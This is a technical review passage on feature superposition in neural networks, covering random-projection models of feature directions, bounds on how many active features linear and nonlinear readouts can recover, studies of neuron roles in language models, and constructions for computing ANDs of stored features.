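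Words that the network reconstructed poorly still formed meaningful clusters, because the network placed them along directions they shared with related words. In the 200-dimensional network, words from medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology had separate regions, although the network reconstructed many of them only partially.

Most words also did not rely on shared patterns enough for a linear readout to work. In one network with d = 800, Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recoverable if a readout explained at least about half of its variance. A linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one. The remaining 5,405 presumably fell below the threshold with either. In a test on the months alone, a linear readout explained 98% of their variance, even though no two months were orthogonal.

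This network is very different from a language model. Prieto and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, and again found clusters and a circle of months. But they trained it to list the words that had appeared so far, which rewards storing words much more directly than predicting the next word does.

Such patterns can also arise without co-occurrence. In another experiment, a network learned to predict the compass direction from one US city to another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the network couldn't learn a map from which cities occurred together. It still arranged the cities by latitude and longitude, because the task required those values. Keeping only the directions that encoded them reduced accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing those directions reduced it to 22.4%. A random projection would produce neither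 pattern, but a circle or a map in the directions isn't enough to tell whether co-occurrence or the task produced it.

### Comparing separate training runs

If overlaps follow the data, two networks trained on similar data should give the same pairs of features similar overlaps, even if they start from different random weights. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with an artificial classification task. Each input contained evidence for n classes, and the network had to pick the class with the most evidence. The network first compressed the input to d dimensions, where n was three times d.

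Researchers trained ten networks for each setting and listed the overlaps between all pairs of class directions in each network. They then computed the correlation between the lists for each pair of networks. Since rotations preserve overlaps, two networks can have the same overlaps even if their individual directions look entirely different. Independent random projections would give a correlation of 0 on average.

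| Correlations between classes in the data | 6 classes, d = 2 | 30 classes, d = 10 | 90 classes, d = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| In pairs | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Global | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Largely the same classes overlapped across networks when the correlations were global, meaning that they involved all the classes. Correlating the classes only in pairs left most of the overlaps undetermined, because 90 classes have 4,005 possible pairs and only 45 of these were correlated.

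The agreement of 0.17 without correlations is small but well above chance. For 90 classes, the correlation between two random lists would typically be within about 0.02 of zero. The result is surprising because, if the classes are interchangeable, nothing in the task makes one pair more likely to overlap than another, so the expected agreement is zero. The ten networks probably shared something else that distinguished the classes, such as the same training sample.

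Networks with the same overlaps are vulnerable to the same attacks. The smallest change to the input that makes a network mistake class i for class j alters each part of the input in proportion to the inner product of that part's direction with aⱼ − aᵢ. Attacks that Stevinson and colleagues found with a standard search method closely matched this prediction, with an average cosine of at least 0.92. As the networks' overlaps became more similar, the share of attacks on one network that also worked on another rose from 5% to 98%.

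Stevinson and colleagues found similar agreement in image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. On four image datasets, their measure of agreement between training runs ranged from 0.80 to 0.99. It was just as high when this layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. That is enough for all the class directions to be orthogonal, so a lack of space doesn't explain the overlaps. A more likely reason is that the same classes were hard to tell apart in each run. In an earlier version of the experiment, for example, "cat" and "dog" had similar directions.

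The agreement disappeared when Stevinson and colleagues adapted a network pretrained on millions of images to ten classes, which it then distinguished almost perfectly. The class directions were about equally far apart, and which classes were next to each other varied randomly between runs. The spacing was still more even than independent random directions would give.

### Neurons with one main role

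If a layer stores features by random projection, each neuron should also respond to many features that are usually unrelated. When the neurons are the rows of a dense Gaussian matrix, every feature has some weight on every neuron. Suppose the layer stores a million features this way and a neuron responds only to features whose weight is at least four standard deviations above zero. It would still respond to about 32 features. Sparse random matrices reduce the number of neurons per feature, but as the polynomial construction showed, each neuron may still help represent thousands of features.

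Cammarata's estimates for Qwen3-32B look very different. Roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the overall argument a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

How neurons acquire extra roles may be more informative than the exact percentages. In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" later detected "diy" and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the final neuron might think it mixed unrelated things. Cammarata also trained versions of an image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead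 of neurons that combined unrelated objects. They grouped features by meaning, which random assignment would not do.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), analysed Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. The study identified each neuron's roles by looking at which parts of the network activate it and which parts use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that accounted for most of their effect, but some had several unrelated roles.

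Both studies focus on strong activations. Small random overlaps would mostly cause weak activations, so a feature's clear role at high activation doesn't rule out such overlaps. But Tigges and colleagues found that setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so weak activations seem to contribute little to its predictions.

That figure may not hold for other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that 23 open models need to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, compared with 7.8% in the Qwen model. The number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold. These results measure how many neurons matter at once, not whether each one has a single role.

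Shone and Dunlap avoid part of the problem by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it contributes the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A model can therefore spread a fact over many neurons without assigning it to them at random.

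All this is strong evidence against a random projection from features to neurons. But two neurons with clear, unrelated roles could still add vectors to the residual stream that overlap just as much as random directions do.

### When random directions are a good approximation

For unrelated features, random directions may still be a reasonable model. If features are rare and only weakly correlated, Prieto and colleagues expect interference to behave like unstructured noise, because the other active features provide almost no information about the one being read. The low agreement between Stevinson and colleagues' networks on uncorrelated data also suggests that chance, or at least the starting weights, determines most of these overlaps.

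Nearly all pairs of features in a language model are probably unrelated. If a model stores a million features and each is related to 100 others, only about one pair in 10,000 is related. Even large overlaps between related features would hardly affect a histogram of all overlaps.

Only active features cause interference, and features that are active together are much more likely to be related than two features picked at random. For example, suppose a model of width 4,096 reads an absent feature while 50 others are active. If 40 of them are unrelated to it and have random overlaps with it, their combined interference is typically about 0.1 in size. If the other ten are related to it and each overlaps with it by 0.1, they add a total of 1.

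A model based on random directions would describe 99.99% of the pairs correctly in this example, but it would underestimate the interference by a factor of about ten. A probe along the absent feature's own direction would read about 1, the same as if the feature were present. Whether the network could avoid this mistake would depend on its biases and on whether it uses better probes.

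## Linear readout when several features are active, 2024–2026

If feature directions are random, we can calculate how much interference to expect from k active features and how large k can be before a linear readout fails. Suppose the n feature directions are independent random unit vectors and, as in the toy models, each feature's probe is its own direction.

### Noise from k active features

The reading for feature i is its own value zᵢ plus interference, the sum of zⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ over the other active features. Each overlap ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ has mean 0 and variance 1/d. For a given probe, the overlaps are independent, so their variances add. If k other features are active at full strength, the interference has variance k/d and standard deviation √(k/d).

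The activation vector is the sum of k nearly orthogonal unit vectors, so its length is about √k. The probe for an absent feature is independent of that sum, so their inner product behaves like √k times the overlap between two random unit vectors. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves an exact version for Gaussian directions, in which the readings for absent features are independent Gaussian numbers, given the length of the activation vector.

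The table applies this to a million features in 4,096 dimensions. A reading of 0.5 is halfway between an absent feature and one active at full strength.

| Active features | Typical interference | Absent features that read above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | practically none |
| 26 | 0.08 | 0.0002 on average |
| 50 | 0.11 | about 3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 690 |
| 200 | 0.22 | about 12,000 |

With 26 active features, at least one absent feature reads as closer to present than absent on only about one input in 6,000. With 100 active, these false readings outnumber the real features by almost seven to one. The interference grows slowly, but there are nearly a million absent features, so even a low error rate produces many false readings.

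The lemma limits the largest overlap between directions, so it is a poor guide to typical interference. For a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the union bound on the largest overlap is 0.116, while a typical overlap is 0.016. Treating every overlap as the largest would overestimate the interference from 50 features by a factor of seven.

Features at partial strength cause less interference, because its variance is the sum of the squared feature values divided by d. One feature at full strength and 99 at a tenth produce a typical interference of 0.02, compared with 0.16 for 100 at full strength. Interference also makes a feature's strength harder to measure. When typical interference is 0.08, a linear readout usually shows whether a feature is on, but can't reliably separate a strength of 0.5 from one of 0.6.

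### From the lemma to two different counts

Applying the lemma to whole inputs leads to similar limits. If we divide a sum of k one-hot vectors by √k, as in Larsen and Nelson's proof, the result has length 1. Its inner product with a feature's one-hot vector is 1/√k if the feature is active and 0 if it isn't.

After a random projection, this inner product must still show whether the feature is active. An error of ε in a feature's value corresponds to an error of ε/√k in the inner product, because we divided the input by √k. The lemma preserves all the inner products on a list of N vectors to within a tolerance τ if d is proportional to ln N / τ². Substituting ε/√k for τ gives a dimension proportional to

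k ln N / ε².

If the list consists of n one-hot vectors and a fixed set of at most n^c inputs, for some constant c, then ln N is proportional to ln n, and d is of order k ln n.

If the list has to contain every possible set of k active features, N is close to n^k/k!. For a million features and k = 4, that is about 4 × 10²² sets. The logarithm is then about k times as large as before, so d is of order k² log n instead of k log n. Both counts appear in the literature as the number of dimensions that linear readout needs. They are consistent because k log n is for inputs fixed before the directions are drawn, and k² log n is for every input at once.

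### One input at a time

The shortest useful list contains a single input. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, works out the constants for this case. Choose any k features and give them any values between −1 and 1, then draw the directions. With probability at least 1 − δ, all n readings are within ε of the true values if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

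The proof resembles that of the lemma. Let U be the overlap of a probe with a random direction. Vompa shows that the mean of e^(λU) is at most e^(λ²/(2d)) for every λ, the same property that made Achlioptas's random entries work. These means multiply across the k active features, so the corresponding mean for the total interference is at most e^(λ²k/(2d)). By the same steps as in the lemma, the interference on one probe exceeds ε in size with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/(2k)), and the union bound over n probes gives the result.

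For d = 4,096, n = 1,000,000, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the condition allows 26 active features. This limit falls relatively slowly as the number of inputs grows. If the readings must be correct for every one of a million inputs fixed in advance, the same bound allows 15 active features, and for a trillion inputs it allows 10.

Vompa's theorem also covers noise that doesn't come from features, by reserving part of the tolerance for it. Reserving half would lower the limit from 26 active features to 6. Vompa notes that the variances of independent errors add, so in practice one source of error can take up whatever tolerance the other leaves.

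To check how tight the bound is, Vompa simulated random directions with k between 2 and 24, n between 512 and 4,096, and d between 64 and 512. Vompa ran 40,000 trials per setting and kept only settings with at least 100 failures, which limited random error in the measured failure rates to about 10%. As failures became rarer, the measured rate approached the rate calculated by treating interference as exactly Gaussian. If this also holds at the larger sizes in our example, about 31 features can be active with 99% confidence, so the proven figure of 26 is only slightly too low.

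Allowing an error of 0.5 for every feature isn't quite the best way to separate active features from absent ones. The largest of n − k absent readings is about √(2 ln(n − k)) standard deviations above 0. The lowest of k active readings is only about √(2 ln k) standard deviations below 1, because there are far fewer of them. The two groups stay apart if these distances add up to less than 1, and since one standard deviation is √(k/d), this requires

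d > k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))².

Li and colleagues prove that this is a sharp threshold when k and n/k are large. A single cut-off separates the groups on almost every draw slightly above the threshold, but no single cut-off does slightly below it. The formula gives about 62 active features in our example, with the cut-off somewhat above 0.5.

### Every input at once

Garg and colleagues ask for much more. They separate the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that the activations equal Az. Linear accessibility means that fixed probes b₁, …, bₙ recover the features from the activations, with

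|⟨bᵢ, Az⟩ − zᵢ| < ε

for every feature i and every vector z that has at most k nonzero entries, all between −1 and 1. Interpretability researchers have often treated these claims as equivalent. In the triangle of three features from the beginning, the representation is linear, but no fixed probes can read two active features correctly.

Garg and colleagues show that linear accessibility is possible by using each feature's own direction as its probe and keeping the overlap between any two directions below ε/k. The total interference from k active features then stays below ε, even if every contribution has the same sign. By the calculation for random signs, suitable directions exist if d is at least 4k² ln n / ε². The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with d for fixed k and ε.

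In our example, the overlaps must stay below 0.5/k when k features are active. For k = 4 the limit is 0.125, and a random matrix meets it with a probability of at least 98.7%. For k = 5 the limit is 0.1, and about 80 of the 500 billion pairs will typically exceed it. So this method guarantees that a linear readout works for every set of 4 active features, compared with 26 active features for a single input fixed in advance.

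The limit of 4 comes partly from the method of proof, which keeps every overlap below 0.1. This is stricter than necessary, because five active features cause an error only if their overlaps with one probe add up to 0.5. Applying Vompa's bound for a single probe to every choice of five features, with every combination of signs, shows that the probability of any such error is less than one in a billion, so random directions almost certainly work for every set of 5. They can't do much better, because for a typical probe the eight largest of the million overlaps already add up to about 0.56.

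The polynomial construction in 3,721 dimensions does better, and it has room for all million features. Its overlaps are at most 3/61, so ten active features cause interference of at most 30/61, or about 0.49, and the readout works for every set of ten.

### Why the dimension grows with k²

Choosing better directions and using separate probes can't remove the factor of k², as a short argument from Welch's bound shows. If n is much larger than d and each probe reads 1 for its own feature, then some probe has a root mean square reading of at least about 1/√d for the other features. The k largest of these readings in absolute value have an average at least as large. An input that activates those k features, with signs that make all the contributions positive, causes an interference of at least k/√d. Keeping this below ε requires d to be at least about k²/ε². With 4,096 dimensions, no linear readout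 can therefore guarantee an error below 0.5 when more than about 32 features are active.

Garg and colleagues prove that the dimension also has to grow with n once n is large, which this argument doesn't show. They combine Alon's bound on the rank of matrices close to the identity with Turán's theorem about graphs. The steps are easiest to follow for k = 4.

Suppose d is too small, and call two features interfering if the output of one's probe exceeds ε/4 in absolute value when the other is active at full strength. By Alon's bound, any group of n/17 features must contain an interfering pair. By Turán's theorem, the number of interfering pairs under this condition is smallest when the features form about n/17 clusters of 17, and each feature interferes with the other 16 in its cluster.

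In each pair, perhaps only one feature interferes with the other's probe. A probe therefore picks up interference from at least eight other features on average, so at least one probe has eight or more such features. At least four of those eight interfere with the same sign. If those four are active together, the error is more than 4 × ε/4 = ε, which contradicts the assumption that the readout works.

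For general k, the clusters have 4k + 1 features, and d must be at least proportional to

k² ln(n/k) / ln k,

with a constant that depends on ε. This is smaller than the upper bound of k² ln n only by a factor of about ln k. The theorem requires n to be large compared with k³/ε². It also has a version for features that are only ever on or off, where each probe just has to separate the two cases.

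*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the lower bound applies to the largest error over all inputs with at most k active features. A readout could break this limit and still be accurate on average for the inputs a network actually receives.

### Overlapping directions with separate probes

The "cat" and "happy" example showed that two feature directions can overlap heavily without interfering if the probes are chosen separately. Garg and colleagues extend this to exponentially many features.

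Their construction starts with nearly orthogonal vectors c₁, …, cₙ and adds two extra vectors, p and q. Feature i has the direction cᵢ + λp and the probe cᵢ + λq. If p and q are orthogonal to each other and to all the other vectors, which takes two additional dimensions, then

⟨cᵢ + λq, cⱼ + λp⟩ = ⟨cᵢ, cⱼ⟩.

The readings are therefore exactly what they would be without p and q, but the angles between directions are very different. If the vectors all have length 1 and λ = 3, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two probes. A feature's direction and its own probe have a cosine of only 0.1. Someone who measured only these cosines might conclude that the features were almost impossible to read separately.

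This is possible because the vectors in the example are long: every direction and probe has length √10, or about 3.2. Garg and colleagues prove that if all the lengths are close to 1 and the allowed error is small, each probe must nearly coincide with its feature's direction, and different features must have nearly orthogonal directions.

A shared component like p may also explain the high average overlaps of token vectors in some models. Sparse autoencoders have a similar pair of vectors for each feature, one for detecting it and one for rebuilding the activations. Garg and colleagues suggest that researchers don't need to decide which is the feature's true direction, because the first is a probe and the second is a representation vector.

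### What if activations need not be sums?

The factor of k² also depends on linear representation. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) study what happens without it, for search engines that represent queries and documents as unit vectors. A query's vector should have an inner product of at least m, called the margin, with the vectors of relevant documents and at most −m with those of all other documents.

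Retrieval becomes a linear readout problem if we treat the documents' vectors as probes and a query's vector as the activations for one set of k active features. Here, each set can have whatever vector suits it best, instead of the sum of k fixed directions. With unlimited dimensions, the largest margin that works for every set of k features is about 1/(2√k).

Earlier work applied the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to every pair of a query and a document. The error had to be smaller than the margin, and the pairs had to cover every set of relevant documents, which again gave a dimension of order k² log n. Bangachev and colleagues apply the lemma only to combinations of the documents' vectors. They reverse the vectors of the irrelevant documents and consider all weighted averages of the resulting vectors and those of the relevant documents. A query vector with margin m exists exactly when none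 of these averages is shorter than m. The projection therefore only has to preserve lengths to within a fixed percentage, regardless of k. This removes one factor of k, and they prove that a dimension of order k log(n/k) is sufficient and necessary for a margin of order 1/√k.

If no margin is required, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough. For a million documents and k = 4, that is 9 dimensions, but the construction guarantees a margin of only about 10⁻⁵¹, so a tiny error would ruin the readout.

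A network could benefit from this only if its earlier layers adjusted the activations to each combination of features. Vompa tested a limited version, which still adds up fixed directions but changes the strengths of the active features to offset their interference. For each input, Vompa searched by computer for the strengths that best separated the active readings from the absent ones. With 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, this recovered the active features better than the ordinary sum.

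### Classifiers with a margin

The theorem that linear classifiers with a margin still work after random projection is older than the work on stored features. *On the Perceptron's Compression* (2018) credits this use of random projection to Arriaga and Vempala, who called classes separated by a margin robust concepts. Telling elephants from dogs is an easier problem of this kind than telling African elephants from Indian ones. The same projection works for all the robust concepts on a fixed set of points.

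The margin has to be measured relative to the lengths of the vectors. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two points above a horizontal line and two below it. As the points move far apart horizontally, the vertical gap between the classes stays the same, but the margin relative to length shrinks towards zero and a projection onto a random line becomes less likely to keep the classes separate.

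Shi and colleagues' guarantee, that a relative margin of γ shrinks to no less than γ − 2ε/(1 − ε), holds for M points with probability at least 1 − δ if

d > 12 ln(6M/δ) / (3ε² − 2ε³).

The margin stays positive only if ε is smaller than about γ/2, so the required dimension grows as 1/γ². An input with k active features has length √k, and detecting one of those features gives a relative margin of order 1/√k. The theorem therefore requires a dimension of order k log M, the same as for a fixed list of inputs.

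An earlier result by Balcan, Blum and Vempala, which Shi and colleagues describe, allows some errors. A dimension proportional to ln(1/(ρδ)) / γ² is enough to keep half the margin on all but a fraction ρ of the inputs. This formula doesn't include the number of inputs or features, so if it's acceptable to misread a feature on one input in a thousand, the necessary width depends on k but not on how many other features the network stores. The factor of log n comes from requiring every feature to be read correctly at the same time.

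### Twenty features that imitate another

The difference between one input and all inputs is easiest to see when the directions are known. If a million features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, an overlap of 0.05 is 3.2 standard deviations above zero, so about 690 of the other features overlap with the probe for a given feature by more than that.

If any 20 of those 690 features are active at full strength and the chosen feature is absent, the chosen feature's probe reads more than 20 × 0.05 = 1, as if the feature were fully present. The readings for the 20 active features are also about 1, so the false reading doesn't stand out. About 10³⁸ sets of 20 features have this effect, and nearly every other feature has a similar number of such sets. Active features with overlaps below −0.05 can instead hide a feature that is present.

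But interference this large is very unlikely to arise by chance. If the 20 active features are chosen without regard to the directions, their typical interference is 0.07, and the probability that it reaches 1 on a given probe is less than 10⁻⁴⁴. Even with a million probes, the probability that it reaches 1 on any of them is less than 10⁻³⁸.

An attacker could get the same effect by activating all 690 of those features at less than 3% of full strength, because their overlaps average about 0.054 and add up to about 37. A guarantee limited to four active features, or even to ten, doesn't cover this input.

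### Ordinary and adversarial inputs

For ordinary inputs, a guarantee like Vompa's seems more relevant. It allows a 1% chance of failure for each input, so a random matrix should fail on at most about 1% of inputs on average. Training usually rewards low average loss, so a network can tolerate some failures. Guaranteeing correct readings for every possible combination of features would waste most of the network's capacity on combinations that never occur.

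The guarantee holds for any set of active features, even ones related in meaning such as "December", "snow" and "Christmas", as long as the directions are independent of the set. In a trained network they aren't, because training adjusts the directions to the inputs. This can help, as when Prieto and colleagues' network used December to support its reading of Christmas, but it can also make unusual combinations harder to read. Vompa argues that reasoning about new combinations, such as "Christmas in July", requires keeping interference under control even when familiar context is missing. Vompa also acknowledges that the theorem assumes uniformly random directions, and that it remains unknown how far language models rely on linear accessibility.

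The limit for every input applies to adversarial inputs, because an attacker can choose the active features after the directions are fixed, which the guarantee for a single input does not allow. The interference can then grow in proportion to k instead of √k. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* finds the same difference between almost all sets of active features and every set when the readout applies a ReLU to each reading. This readout recovers almost all sets up to size of order d / log n, but with Gaussian directions the result for every set holds only up to order √(d / log n).

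The attacks that Stevinson and colleagues studied exploit this by making many small overlaps add up. Images are relatively easy to change this way because every pixel can vary a little. An attacker has less freedom with text, since there may be no sentence that activates a particular 20 features and little else.

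## Nonlinear readout and computation on stored features, 2022–2026

With 4,096 dimensions, no linear readout can guarantee an error below 0.5 when more than about 32 features are active. This limit comes from using fixed probes, since random directions preserve enough information to recover more active features than that.

Suppose each input has a million features, each with the value −1, 0 or 1, and at most 60 of them are nonzero. The probability that a Gaussian matrix projecting to d dimensions shrinks a given vector to half its length or less is at most (¼e^(3/4))^(d/2), which is about 10⁻⁵⁶⁶ for d = 4,096. Two inputs can differ in about 10⁵⁵⁷ ways. By the union bound, the matrix almost certainly keeps every pair of inputs at least half as far apart as before.

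### A readout exists, but it may be enormous

One feature's value never differs between two inputs by more than the distance between them. After the projection, it therefore changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it is a Lipschitz function of the activations with constant 2. Like any Lipschitz function whose values are single numbers, it extends to the whole space with the same constant. If v(p) is the feature's value for input p, one extension is

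G(x) = min over all inputs p of [v(p) + 2‖x − Ap‖].

When x is the projection of some input p, the term for p gives the correct value, and the Lipschitz condition prevents any other term from being smaller. Noise of length 0.1 in the activations changes G by at most 0.2.

If the projection preserves distances, every feature has a stable readout. The tolerance on distances can stay constant as k grows, whereas the lemma's argument for linear readout needed a smaller tolerance for larger k. The required dimension is therefore proportional to the logarithm of the number of inputs, and that logarithm is about k ln(n/k).

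But the formula for G has about 10²⁹⁶ terms, one for each possible input. The lemma doesn't provide a shorter formula, and often there isn't one. Since different inputs are at least 1 apart, the same argument gives a readout for any on/off property of the inputs. N inputs have 2^N such properties, while a network with B bits of weights can compute at most 2^B functions. Most of these properties therefore need roughly N bits of weights or more.

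### Decoding by ℓ1 minimization

To recover the features themselves, compressed sensing replaces this huge formula with an optimization problem. Given activations x, ℓ1 minimization finds the vector z′ with the smallest sum of absolute values, Σ|z′ᵢ|, among those that satisfy Az′ = x.

The triangle of three directions in a plane is a small example. Its directions add up to zero, so adding the same number t to all three feature values leaves the activations unchanged. If only feature 1 is active, the candidates are (1 + t, t, t), and the sum of absolute values, |1 + t| + 2|t|, is smallest at the correct answer, t = 0. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the candidates are (1 + t, 1 + t, t). The correct answer has a sum of 2, but t = −1 gives (0, 0, −1), which has a sum of 1. Ruling out negative feature values fixes this, because t then can't be below 0.

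The method works in general when A nearly preserves the length of every sparse vector. Suppose the true vector z has k nonzero entries and another candidate z′ has a sum that is no larger. Their difference h satisfies Ah = 0. The absolute values of h outside the k nonzero positions of z can't add up to more than those within them, or z′ would have the larger sum. So h is concentrated on a few entries and behaves much like a sparse vector. This means A can't map h to zero unless h is zero, so z′ must equal z.

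Vompa cites a condition from Candès that requires A to preserve the squared length of every vector with at most 2k nonzero entries, with a relative error below √2 − 1, or about 41%. The condition uses 2k because two vectors with k nonzero entries each can differ in up to 2k places.

There are infinitely many vectors with at most 2k nonzero entries, and the lemma covers only a finite list. But for each choice of 2k positions, a finite grid is enough, because the map is linear and every other vector is close to a grid point. The grids together contain roughly (n/k)^(2k) points, times a factor exponential in k. The logarithm of this number is proportional to k ln(n/k), and so is the required dimension. Garg and colleagues use this classical result to compare linear probes with nonlinear decoders. To decode every input with k active features, a nonlinear decoder needs a dimension that grows as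 k, while a linear one needs a dimension that grows almost as fast as k².

The projection must roughly preserve the lengths of sparse vectors, not just keep them nonzero. In exact arithmetic, 4,096 dimensions determine the values of up to 2,048 active features, because 4,096 columns of a Gaussian matrix can't cancel completely. But some combinations of columns nearly cancel, and a tiny error in the activations could then completely change the recovered values.

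### What a ReLU adds to a probe

ℓ1 minimization takes many steps, while a network layer has only a linear map, a bias and an activation function such as ReLU. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* compares linear and ReLU readouts for the toy-model case of two rare features stored in opposite directions in one dimension. The best linear estimate of either feature explains half of its variance, however rare the features are, while the share that a ReLU readout explains approaches 100% as they become rarer.

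However, the sign of the activation already shows which of the two features is active. The ReLU makes the value more accurate but doesn't detect any feature that a linear probe with a threshold would miss. Garg and colleagues prove this in general. An increasing activation function never reverses the order of two readings, so if its outputs separate inputs that contain a feature from inputs that don't, the original linear readings already do too.

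Garg and colleagues also show that their lower bound, under which d must grow almost as fast as k², still holds when each probe only has to tell whether a feature is on or off, provided that k is less than √n. A bias and an activation function therefore don't substantially increase the number of active features that a layer can handle in the worst case. The ReLU helped in the toy models of 2022 because training minimized the average error rather than the worst-case error. Garg and colleagues leave open what a two-layer decoder could do.

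### Functions of several features

A network also has to compute new features from stored ones. XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two features x and y is active, shows why this takes a nonlinear step. For any linear probe, with or without a bias, the outputs at (x, y) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same sum as the outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the first two can't both be above a threshold while the last two are below it.

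Random projection can't make a function readable by a linear probe if no linear probe could read it before. A probe b applied to the projected vector Az gives ⟨b, Az⟩ = ⟨Aᵀb, z⟩, which is the reading of another linear probe, Aᵀb, on the original features z. But projection can make a linear probe insufficient where one worked before. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that a linear boundary between concepts may no longer be linear after projection to fewer dimensions.

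One neuron is enough to compute the XOR of two features, x and y. ReLU(x + y − 1) computes AND, since it equals 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise, and XOR is x + y − 2 × AND. But a million features form about 500 billion pairs, so giving each pair its own neuron is impractical.

Computing even a single AND to within a small error requires a margin between on and off. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers the properties "x is positive" and "y is positive" for numbers between −1 and 1. Both jump from 0 to 1 between points that are arbitrarily close, which no Lipschitz function can match. The paper concludes that after any single network layer, no linear probe can tell whether both properties hold. This is too strong, because ReLU(x + 1) − 1 − ReLU(x − y) equals the smaller of x and y, which is positive exactly when both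 are. However, a layer can't give an answer close to 0 or 1 everywhere near the boundary. The paper's constructions avoid this problem by using on/off features that probes can read to within a small error ε.

### Computing every AND with shared neurons

Hänni and colleagues compute the AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than pairs by using each neuron for many pairs. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features, counts how many are active, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. To read the AND of two features, a probe averages the outputs of the neurons that take input from both.

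For example, suppose there are a million features and 200,000 neurons, and each feature feeds a random 2% of the neurons. About 80 neurons then receive both features in any given pair. Suppose five features are active. If only one feature in the pair is active, these neurons respond only to the other four active features, and their average response is about 4 × 0.02 = 0.08. If both are active, the average is about 1.06. For any input fixed in advance, the probability that at least one of the 500 billion pair readings falls on the wrong side of ½ is less than one in a million.

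The theorem for this construction requires a number of neurons proportional to a power of ln n, divided by ε². The proof uses the eighth power, which is more than a billion for a million features. The example therefore does much better than the theorem guarantees.

The example also assumes that each feature has its own input. If the features are in superposition, the layer must first read them, and each neuron adds up the reading errors of all the features that feed it. For this case, the paper's abstract gives about n^(2/3) neurons and its one-layer theorem gives about √n, ignoring logarithms in both. A rough estimate supports the larger figure if the feature directions are unrelated to the neurons' connections. Each neuron receives about n/√d features, each with a reading error of about 1/√d, and the total error stays below 1 only if d exceeds n^(2/3).

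Even a layer with random Gaussian weights lets a linear probe read the AND of a pair of features. The probe adds the activations of neurons that both features push in the same direction and subtracts those of neurons they push in opposite directions. The two sums cancel on average if either feature is absent, but the added neurons tend to be more active when both are present. Hänni and colleagues prove that the error is about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, even if the number of features is a large power of d.

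This may explain why Samuel Marks could read XORs of arbitrary concepts from language models with linear probes. It also makes probing less informative, because a successful probe may have found a combination of features that the model never uses.

### Computing a chosen list of functions

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, require more of the network, which must compute M chosen ANDs and store the results in superposition for the next layer to use.

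The basic construction gives each output its own random set of neurons. The network sends both input features to that set, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so the neurons stay active only if both features are present. It then averages over the set and writes the result along a new sparse random direction. The matrices that read and write the features have n or M rows or columns, but multiplying them in advance gives d × d matrices, so the network never has to hold the full list of feature values.

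A feature used in too many outputs would cause interference almost everywhere, so Adler and Shavit use one reusable set of neurons for each input feature that appears in more than M^(1/4) outputs (about 32 for a million outputs). With at most two features active, the whole construction needs about √M ln M neurons, or 13,800 for a million outputs, ignoring constants. For v active features, this number grows by a factor of v2^v ln n. With ten active features, v2^v alone is more than 10,000.

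They also prove, by counting the possible lists of outputs, that no design can use far fewer neurons. With a million input features, there are 500 billion pairs, so specifying one AND takes about 39 bits. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with eight-bit entries contains 134 million bits, so it can specify at most about 3.5 million ANDs in a fixed order. In general, a network with a constant number of such matrices, and a constant number of bits per entry, can compute at most about d²/ln d chosen outputs. This limit still holds, up to a constant, if the network is wrong on a small fraction of inputs. It also applies to any arrangement of directions, because the argument doesn't involve angles.

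Storage is much less limited, since the number of nearly orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with d. The result for random layers doesn't contradict the limit on computation, because a random layer makes the same ANDs readable for every task. Which ANDs are used depends on the probes, which aren't part of the layer.

Li and colleagues study how wide the stored vector must be if every AND has its own threshold unit. With random feature directions, the probe aᵢ + aⱼ reads about 2 if both features are active, 1 if one is, and 0 if neither is. For randomly chosen active features, a single threshold almost always gets every AND right if d is slightly above

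k(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))²

and almost never does if d is slightly below it, when k and n/k are large. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this allows 24 active features, compared with 62 for reading the features individually. The best threshold in this case is about 1.6. A threshold of 1.5 would allow only 17 active features, because about 24 million pairs contain exactly one active feature while only 276 contain two, so false positives are the greater danger. The formula concerns only the width of the stored vector, and the ANDs would still need 500 billion threshold units.

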